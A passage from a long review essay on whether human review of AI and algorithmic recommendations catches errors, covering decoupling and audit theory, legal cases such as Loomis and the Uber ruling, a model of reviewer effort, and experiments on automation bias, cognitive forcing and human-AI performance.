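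This can happen without fraud. Managers and staff assume that each other's work is being done properly, and outsiders seldom check. A compliance officer may sincerely believe that recruiters read the red applications. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found both deliberate and unplanned decoupling. Managers tended to fake compliance when outsiders could not see what the company did. When outsiders wanted conflicting things, a gap between policy and practice could open simply because managers interpreted the situation differently, so punishing dishonesty would do little to close it.

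Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so a careless review of the red scores usually goes unnoticed. A bank that wrongly blocks a customer's card soon hears about it. If Meyer and Rowan are right, human review is more likely to be a formality in recruitment than in card fraud.

They also expect such organisations to avoid data on their own performance, as they say hospitals did with cure rates. That might be why so few organisations measure catch rates, although the cost of seeding cases is a simpler explanation. The paper offers examples and hypotheses but no measurements.

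Lawmakers may have similar motives. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption that policymakers believe in the practices they promote. A legislator who mainly needs to be seen acting on AI could be content with a review requirement that companies can meet cheaply.

### Following the policy and missing the aim

A company that does everything its policy requires may still not get the result it wants. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends and distinguish it from a gap between policy and practice.

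The recruiter who clicks "reject" without opening the application illustrates the policy–practice gap, because the employer's training tells recruiters to review every score. If the recruiter instead read each application for ten minutes and changed every score they disagreed with, that gap would close. But if this recruiter resembled reviewer B in the earlier table, who replaced more correct recommendations than wrong ones, the employer would have a means–ends gap, because it would be paying for careful review that made its decisions worse.

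An inspector can often find a policy–practice gap by checking time stamps or watching people work, but finding a means–ends gap requires data on which decisions were right. Enforcement can close the first gap and open the second. If the employer requires ten minutes for every application, recruiters follow the rule but can no longer hurry through obvious cases to spend an hour on a doubtful one.

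Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends gaps have become the more common and more consequential kind, as outside pressure pushes organisations to practise what they announce. They predict that organisations unable to tell whether their methods work will build increasingly complex internal structures, reform them constantly and divert resources from their main purpose. An employer embarrassed by a bad rejection might add a second signature, then a form for the reasons, then a committee to read the forms. It could prove that each addition existed without knowing whether errors had fallen. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly urges researchers to examine how corporate social responsibility activities affect society, not just whether companies carry them out.

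### Checking what can be checked

When outsiders want proof of review, an organisation has to decide what to count. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. According to LSE, where Power works, governments moved from direct control to indirect control through regulators and organisations' internal checks. Organisations then adopted numerical performance measures partly so that someone could audit them.

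In AI review, completed reviews, training attendance and minutes per case are much easier to measure than good judgement. An employer that knows its auditor will ask for the completion rate therefore has reason to raise it to 100%, even if recruiters must then give less thought to each application. The auditor could still truthfully confirm that the control operated as described.

Shore and Wright (2026) recall, in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, that measures of efficiency and productivity drew their attention away from teaching, research and pastoral care, while public bodies across Britain produced records and minutes for auditors to inspect. This is testimony from two critics of auditing, and it doesn't establish how much teaching suffered. Some of what the auditors wanted may also have been worth having.

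Power has since tried to explain why people keep up such practices even after widespread criticism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power argues that theories based on legitimacy are good at explaining why an organisation adopts a doubtful practice but weaker on why the practice persists. Power proposes that the audit trail explains this persistence, because people who spend their days making their work traceable come to think of the work in those terms. A recruiter trained to complete a log entry for every applicant may, after a year, see completing the entry as the job. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power presents this model as a belated answer to critics of the original book.

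### When the procedure becomes the legal standard

Organisations that adopt procedures to look good could in principle be found out, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the legal system may come to accept the appearance as compliance. American law forbids employment discrimination but leaves employers to work out how to comply. Employers respond with policies, training and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm. Once most large employers have these measures, they look like what any reasonable employer would do. Lawyers then cite them in court, and judges begin to treat their presence as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because the law takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

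Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory depended on something they could not observe directly, such as an employer's motive. It is just as hard to observe whether a recruiter really thought about an application.

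The legal scholar Ari Waldman extended the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use broad terms, and companies respond with privacy officers, impact assessments, training and software from compliance vendors. Waldman argues that these can take the place of real protection while engineers design products much as they would have anyway.

Employers and their software suppliers also have time to establish what "meaningful human involvement" means in practice, because the British statute doesn't define it and the ICO's criteria are still a draft. If they settle on an override button and an annual course, and tribunals accept that, the recruiter's quick clicks will be lawful. Amsterdam judges, however, rejected Uber's reviewers as symbolic.

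### False security and misplaced blame

Green argues that a review step that catches few errors is harmful because it makes officials more willing to adopt bad systems and then exposes the wrong people to blame.

The Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis* illustrates the false security that human oversight can create. The state's supreme court worried that risk scores might be inaccurate or biased, but it allowed them because judges kept their discretion. That discretion eased the court's concern without making the scores more accurate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this can't be the general rule, because scores can improve sentencing only if they are allowed to change some sentences.

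Human review also lets an agency promote a system while shifting responsibility for its decisions to staff. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a person would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the detective partly responsible, but assigns more of the responsibility to the people who chose such a system.

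The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the institution behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the operators' panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. A recruiter who sees a red score without the reasons for it is in a similar position.

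These cases are good evidence that institutions shift blame, but weaker evidence of false security, which depends on what officials would have done without a review step. Detroit, for example, might have bought facial recognition even if nobody had promised that a detective would check the matches.

Green also argues that if reviewers did catch every error, it would be harder to oppose tools that critics consider unjust even when accurate, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance. People who think inaccuracy is the main problem with such tools will see this as a point in favour of review.

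Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, would require evidence and public approval before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first ask whether the use should be ruled out altogether, how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion, while a trustworthy one could handle most decisions that need little. Green warns that too much human involvement in those low-discretion decisions might make the results worse. In mixed cases people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Developers would test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring this once the algorithm is in use.

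For the approval stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval before using it.

But a written justification followed by a vote is itself a review step. Meyer and Rowan would expect busy councillors to accept a professional-looking report at face value. Green's requirement for experimental results makes that harder, because an agency can't meet it by describing a procedure. Having someone other than the agency run the experiments would help more.

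### The reviewer's own calculation

These theories concern organisations, but the person at the screen also has to decide how much effort to spend. A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows how skimming can be the sensible choice. Reading a case closely costs the reviewer *c* minutes. The AI is wrong with probability *q*, and a close reader spots an error with probability *s*. Correcting an error is worth *b* to the reviewer, counting credit, satisfaction and avoided blame. Overriding costs *k*, such as the trouble of explaining it to a manager. With *b* and *k* also measured in minutes, the reviewer reads closely only if

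q × s × (b − k) > c.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who reads closely spots 60% of its errors, and each reading takes three minutes. Close reading then leads to a correction in 3% of cases, so the reviewer reads for an average of 100 minutes per error caught. This is worthwhile only if the net benefit of a correction, b − k, is worth more than 100 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, b − k must exceed 500 minutes, which is more than a working day.

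A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose b − k is 150 minutes and the system makes 10,000 recommendations. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer reads closely and catches 300 of the 500 errors, leaving 200. The developer then reduces the error rate to 3%. Reading now requires b − k to exceed about 167 minutes, so the reviewer stops, and all 300 errors get through. (This assumes that skimming catches nothing and that the reviewer makes no false overrides.)

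The applicant's loss counts in this calculation only as far as the recruiter cares about it. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose months of pay, which would easily justify 500 minutes of reading, but the recruiter has to do the reading and the applicant gets most of the benefit.

An organisation can change each of these quantities. Green notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. If these agencies require nothing when the reviewer agrees, they raise *k* and make agreement more attractive. Seeding cases with errors has the opposite effect. Suppose one case in twenty is seeded with an error, the AI is wrong in 1% of the rest, and the reviewer gets the same credit for catching either kind of error. The chance that a case contains an error is then nearly 6%, and the required gain falls from 500 minutes to about 84.

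Fear of being blamed for the system's errors raises *b* if managers trace missed errors to the reviewer. But it can also discourage overrides, because reviewers have to answer alone for a wrong override but can point to the software if they wrongly agreed with it.

The Detroit case shows that the model leaves something out. If the system is wrong 96% of the time and the detective has the same 60% chance of spotting an error, an hour's check is worthwhile when correcting a false match is worth more than about 104 minutes of the detective's time. Perhaps the detective did not know the error rate, or gained little from avoiding a wrongful arrest. Many reviewers also read carefully out of duty, without calculating whether it is worth their time.

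### How an empty procedure can gain force

Critics of decoupling theory reply that organisations sometimes end up following procedures they adopted only for show. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) studies a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted formal budgeting rules while its managers kept allocating money as they pleased. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new methods. These recruits believed in the methods, and as their numbers grew, the agency began to follow its own rules. A company that hires AI reviewers for show may likewise end up with reviewers who expect to be listened to.

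A new boss can have the same effect. Tim Hallett's 2010 study of an American elementary school, *The Myth Incarnate*, describes a principal who enforced accountability policies that teachers had previously been able to ignore. Carrigan (2020), in *Inhabited institutionalism*, reproduces a summary of how the staff tied their everyday work back to official mandates, which Hallett calls *recoupling*. Cleckner and Hallett's *Inhabited Institutionalism* presents this as part of a wider approach to how people's interactions maintain, challenge or transform institutions. Recoupling does not guarantee improvement. In Hallett's school it caused turmoil and distress among the teachers, and it closed only what Bromley and Powell call the policy–practice gap.

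Records can also help outsiders. Uber claimed that its risk team had examined the drivers' cases, which gave the Amsterdam judges something specific to test. The drivers could have won more easily under the rules on automated decisions if Uber had never claimed human review. But a court has very little to examine when a company only promises "responsible AI".

Outside evaluation appears to make organisations somewhat more honest about what they do. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofit organisations' survey answers about their management practices with five million words from their websites. Professional staff and evaluation reduced exaggeration, but mismatches remained common, and ratings led some organisations to play down practices they did have. The comparison covers only what organisations tell the public, so it does not show whether evaluation improved their work.

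### What would count against each theory

If a review step works, a theorist can say in hindsight that the organisation coupled it tightly to the work, and if it fails, that the organisation decoupled it. Theories of decoupling are therefore testable only if someone specifies beforehand where review should fail.

Meyer and Rowan suggested experiments such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections. A researcher could show corporate buyers two otherwise identical AI products, one with an ethics board and one with a measured catch rate. The theory would lose support if buyers ignored the board and chose the product with the measured catch rate, or if organisations regularly dropped review steps that failed such tests while customers and regulators still expected them. It would also lose support if review were equally careful in recruitment and card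 fraud when reviewers had similar time and skill.

Bromley and Powell would be wrong about the importance of means–ends gaps if errors reliably fell wherever organisations enforced their review policies. Evidence to counter Power's argument would show that once auditors began inspecting a review step, reviewers not only produced more paperwork but also caught a larger share of the test cases hidden in their work, without neglecting anything the auditors ignored.

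Edelman's and Waldman's theory predicts that judges and regulators will be more lenient with companies that have elaborate procedures, even when the procedures do not work. A series of rulings based on measured results, regardless of the company's paperwork, would contradict it. One Dutch judgment is not enough to do so, particularly because it was based on the reviewers' qualifications rather than measured results.

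Green's claim about false security would be wrong if agencies forbidden to rely on human review bought the same systems just as readily. The claim about blame would be wrong if inquiries held the leaders who chose a system responsible at least as often as the staff who operated it. Evidence that ordinary reviewers usually leave fewer errors than the algorithm alone would refute the premise behind most of the argument.

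The incentive model is the easiest to test. An employer could randomly vary the share of seeded errors in reviewers' queues, or the credit for catching them, and measure how long reviewers spend on each case and how many errors they catch. If neither changed, reviewers would have to be missing errors because of limits on what they can see, and paying them to look harder would waste money.

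## Experiments with people who review AI recommendations

Unlike most organisations, researchers in experiments usually know which recommendations were wrong, because they choose the errors. They can also have some participants work without the AI, or change one feature of the review at a time. But they mostly have to rely on invented tasks and small payments.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

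The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 experimental currency units, worth about €4.30. An imaginary investment turned the loan into 300 units, and each person decided how much to pay back. On average they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

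The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" kind predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic kind was about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair kind.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. 460 of them had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

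These reviewers had more authority and information than many real reviewers do. They could reject any recommendation and see the reasons for it, and they knew about the system's main fault. In principle, they would meet much of the British test of meaningful involvement.

The reviewers followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted they would. Their override rate might look impressive on its own, since they rejected about 45% of the strongest recommendations, while the Spanish police officers described earlier departed from theirs in 5% of cases.

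Yet the overrides did not prevent discrimination. Without an AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI, which also left Italian applicants at a disadvantage. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the study, qualifies the gender result. The reversal was clearest among male reviewers, and the AI's grade for gender had only a marginal influence of its own, while its grade for nationality had a clearer effect.

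People who nearly ignored the AI still passed on its bias, because giving every recommendation a little weight, without sorting the good from the bad, moves each decision slightly toward what the AI recommends. Reviewers' own preferences also affected decisions, by about the same amount with either AI as without one. The human and AI biases therefore combined, although the review was meant to use one to correct the other.

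The overrides didn't improve performance either.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid by the applicants reviewers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by the applicants reviewers chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

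The professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, with or without an AI. When they had one, they would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. That advantage would probably have been smaller with new applicants, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate group for testing.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, which fits the 55%. This complicates the usual picture of reviewers who approve whatever the AI recommends, because if a company had overcome these reviewers' aversion, the generic AI would have led to more discrimination.

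The design also put fairness in conflict with pay. The generic AI predicted more accurately, so a banker who rejected its advice in order to treat women and Italians equally could expect to earn less. The experiment therefore does not show what reviewers would do if an employer rewarded fair decisions. The conflict is still realistic, because employers seldom do this.

### What the reviewers said about their employers

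The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each and asked them to think aloud as they made more choices. Participants generally said their role was to represent their employer, and they were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. A German banker asked whose side the decision was supposed to take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some participants would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy.

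Thirteen volunteers out of 1,411 are too few to show how common this attitude is, but they help explain why reviewers may not use their formal authority to reject a recommendation. Reviewers may see rejecting one as disloyal, or at least as someone else's responsibility.

In the main survey, 71% of participants said their company had a diversity policy, and 77% of those thought it was implemented well or very well. Most of the interviewees, however, did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems. The two groups differ too much in size to compare properly, but a policy that staff rate highly yet cannot connect to their own decisions resembles what Meyer and Rowan described.

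Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Participants given the fair AI rated it no fairer than others rated the generic AI, even though the researchers had told them which one they had. Although 51% said they preferred male applicants, participants later favoured women when they had no AI.

The interviewees also believed that they could judge individual cases better than software, especially on qualities such as motivation. They had almost no chance to demonstrate this in the experiment, because they saw only six facts about each applicant and never met any of them. In later workshops, hiring professionals objected that income has little relevance to hiring and that a real interview is the most important part of the process.

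They wanted guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends both, but the experiment did not test either.

### When the AI gets worse

The professionals in that study could see the AI's bias described on the screen. A fault is more dangerous when it develops during use and nobody announces it.

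*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with AI assistance. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, but the physicians still did not reliably override the AI. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

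At the start, physicians would have scored about 90% by accepting every AI answer, so using their own judgement lowered their score by about nine percentage points. In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong, so review raised the score from zero to 58%. That 58% is also the share of AI errors the physicians caught, compared with 30% for reviewer A in the earlier example.

As a rough calculation, suppose the physicians always corrected 58% of the AI's wrong answers. To score 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they must also have replaced about one in six of its correct answers with wrong ones. At those two rates, review improves accuracy when the AI is right less than about 78% of the time and lowers accuracy above that. The 78% is only an illustration, because the real rates probably changed from stage to stage, particularly once the cues no longer matched. A hospital would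 still want to know whether review improves or lowers accuracy with its own system.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article, reports that physicians frequently override accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that match what they already thought.

The trial's most worrying result is that so few physicians noticed the decline. According to Neely, the researchers favour having organisations look for patterns across thousands of decisions. They call their results initial evidence. The trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail as abruptly as the one in the trial.

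### Accountability and warnings

If reviewers miss errors because they aren't paying attention, an organisation might try to make them feel responsible. Psychologists tested this approach in studies of aircraft automation long before today's AI.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much an automated aid reduces people's attention. Eighty students flew a simple simulation in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

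The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never did. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain their behaviour, because they thought it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

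Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 in the other group. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but someone who investigated only the new errors would conclude that introducing it was a mistake.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report an earlier test in which holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation, however, checked it more and made fewer errors.

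The pilot result may mean that a sense of responsibility makes people careful, or that careful people are more likely to report feeling responsible. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so a researcher's instruction may add little to their sense of responsibility, whereas a student in a laboratory starts with almost none. Most professional reviewers are probably like the pilots in this respect.

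A more recent hiring experiment, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that the decision was their responsibility. The warning about errors led participants to check more, but the reminder of responsibility, to the researchers' surprise, did not.

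An instruction such as "You remain responsible for the final decision" protects the company if something goes wrong, but this evidence suggests it doesn't make reviewers check more carefully. Telling them that the software makes mistakes seems more useful, which gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that providers help reviewers stay aware of automation bias.

It is less certain that more checking produced better decisions. Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and people who are good at the task may also check more. Kupfer and colleagues attribute two benefits to the warning itself, which are that participants checked more and thought more highly of their own decisions. Given the Joint Research Centre's results, self-assessment is a weak measure of decision quality.

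The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed the data. People who saw highly condensed data spent less time on it, and the researchers recommend showing more detail. The recruiter's red, amber and green scores condense information almost as far as possible.

None of these experiments compares requiring written reasons for every decision with requiring them only for overrides. The earlier model of reviewer effort suggests that an overrides-only rule discourages disagreement. That would reduce both false overrides and corrections, so the rule's effect depends on the reviewer. If it stopped half of the correct overrides and half of the wrong ones, Reviewer A, most of whose overrides were right, would leave 450 errors instead of 400. Reviewer B, most of whose overrides were wrong, would leave 600 instead of 700. Requiring reasons for approvals too would avoid discouraging disagreement,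 but it would add work to every case, and reviewers might paste in the same sentence each time.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this and similar techniques *cognitive forcing*, because they make it difficult to accept an answer without thinking.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested different ways of presenting AI suggestions. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button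 to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. Each person worked under one or two of these conditions.

| Share of ingredients correctly identified | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the obstacles raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27% and lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. In the remaining cases, people rejected the suggestion but made a different mistake. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even with an obstacle, the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by nearly half.

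Total accuracy rose by only one point. The catch rate rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which by itself would have raised total accuracy by nearly five points. This implies that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Those two figures are estimates from rounded averages and the fall may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people who think harder about bad advice also second-guess good advice. Both arrangements were less accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%.

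People handled wrong AI suggestions best when using the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses a review screen by staff preference could therefore end up with the one on which staff catch the fewest errors. The benefit also varied between participants. Among those who enjoy demanding thought, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

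In the 2026 heart-sound trial, one group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Chance may account for part of the conflict. The 13-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 48 physicians were divided between the two arrangements. The 2021 result has a similar weakness, since it pools three obstacles that were probably each tried by fewer than 50 people. Deciding first did not differ significantly from the other two, but the study was too small to show that it worked as well as they did.

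The technique may depend on how well reviewers do unaided. On the questions where the AI failed, the online workers could find the right ingredient about half the time on their own, and the obstacle preserved some of that accuracy. Neely gives no figure for physicians working without the AI. If they found the mismatched recordings very hard to classify, they would have had little reason to keep their first opinion when the AI disagreed. If the technique does depend on unaided ability, an employer should measure how well its reviewers do alone before asking them to decide first, and should not expect the technique to help people who cannot see the error.

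The catch rates from these experiments vary widely.

| Experiment | Reviewers | AI answers that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | 6% | At most 35% |
| *To Trust or to Think*, suggestion shown at once | Online workers | 25% | 8% |
| *To Trust or to Think*, cognitive forcing | Online workers | 25% | 27% |
| Heart-sound trial, last stage, AI's answer first | Physicians | 100% | 65% |
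| Heart-sound trial, last stage, own view first | Physicians | 100% | 52% |

The table can't be used to rank reviewers because their tasks differed. A person choosing from ten ingredients has many ways to be wrong, while a person choosing between two options can catch half of all errors by guessing. The table does show that there is no general figure an organisation could use instead of measuring its own.

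### Explanations and feedback

Participants in the meal experiment caught only 8% of errors when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, even though they had explanations. Software companies often hope that such explanations will help reviewers catch more errors.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton in 2022. When participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm, more of them could tell that it was biased. Their decisions did not improve on average, because people can know that advice is bad without knowing the right answer. For example, a recruiter may suspect that a red score is unfair to older applicants without knowing whether a particular applicant would be good at the job.

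Feedback on past decisions did better, improving participants' decisions as well as their ability to spot the bias. Walter suggests that it lets people learn about the algorithm and the reliability of their own judgement. The Joint Research Centre's participants also asked for it. Feedback works only where someone eventually finds out the right answer. A bank learns which borrowers repaid, for example, but an employer would need seeded cases with known answers to give recruiters feedback on their rejections. Walter expects feedback to help most where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same.

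### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most review steps.

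The researchers expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On the measures the experimenters chose, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two opposite results. Where people did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

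The formula for final errors implies that the bird-watchers caught at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, since they removed at least 17 of every 27. In the hotel task, participants made more false overrides than corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits both examples, and it agrees with the suspicion that forming a view first helps only people whose views are good.

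This is uncomfortable for lawmakers, because a review step is most likely to reduce errors where an organisation has least reason to use AI for accuracy. An employer usually buys a system hoping it is better than its staff, or at least as good and much cheaper. If the system is better, a person who checks every decision will on average make the decisions worse. There may still be good reasons for review other than reducing errors, such as giving applicants a person who is accountable to them.

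The type of task also matters. Choosing from fixed options, as most review steps require, produced losses, while creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, produced a small gain that was not statistically significant. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative systems. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 at each step. Still, the earlier and newer sets of studies barely overlap, and their averages are close.

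Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis include the AI working alone. In the rest, an experimenter could report that people did better with AI without knowing whether the people had contributed anything.

Instead of having people review everything, people and AI can handle different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, too few to draw conclusions. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, in contrast to the earlier analysis.

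### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the Joint Research Centre's study, hiring professionals earned about €6 each on average and bankers €4.40. In Buçinca's study, online workers received $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. No participant risked a lawsuit or had a patient waiting. People might well take more care when a mistake could lead to somebody losing a job or dying.

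Reviewers at work might also be less willing to disagree with the AI than participants in the experiment were. In the laboratory, nobody's promotion depended on the experimenter, and no manager had championed the software or counted how many files each reviewer cleared. The interviewees who put their company first were describing these pressures, which the experiment had removed.

Most of the experiments also don't reproduce a real workload. Reviewing twelve pairs of applicants is a brief change from ordinary work, while a recruiter with 10,000 applications faces weeks of reviewing. Only the flight simulation kept participants busy with another task, and its students followed the faulty aid about two-thirds of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Longer experience could instead improve review, since someone who uses one system for a year may learn where it tends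 to fail.

Experiments that rely on online workers may understate what trained staff can do, because these workers benefited less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 meta-analysis. Using professionals solves only part of this problem. The Joint Research Centre recruited experienced professionals, and they chose no better than chance, perhaps because adding up numbers has little to do with the work they know.

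Errors were also far more common than they would be in a good system. Every experiment that planted mistakes showed participants one within the first few dozen cases. A recruiter whose tool is wrong once in a hundred applications may read for a whole day without finding anything to correct, and no participant in these studies had to stay alert for that long.

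## Measured effects in courts, welfare offices and other live settings

Judges and welfare officers may use the same scoring tool for years, and their decisions send people to jail or determine what help they get. Unlike short experiments, studies of these officials can show whether an effect lasts and how people review when they have a reputation to protect. These studies are less good at measuring how often reviewers catch the tool's errors, because researchers haven't planted known errors in its output.

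Most of the field studies that can establish cause and effect come from American criminal courts. The tools there are short checklists that add up points. They are far simpler than current AI, but they are used in the usual way, with software recommending and an official deciding.

### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home or must first deposit money. People who can't pay stay in jail. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

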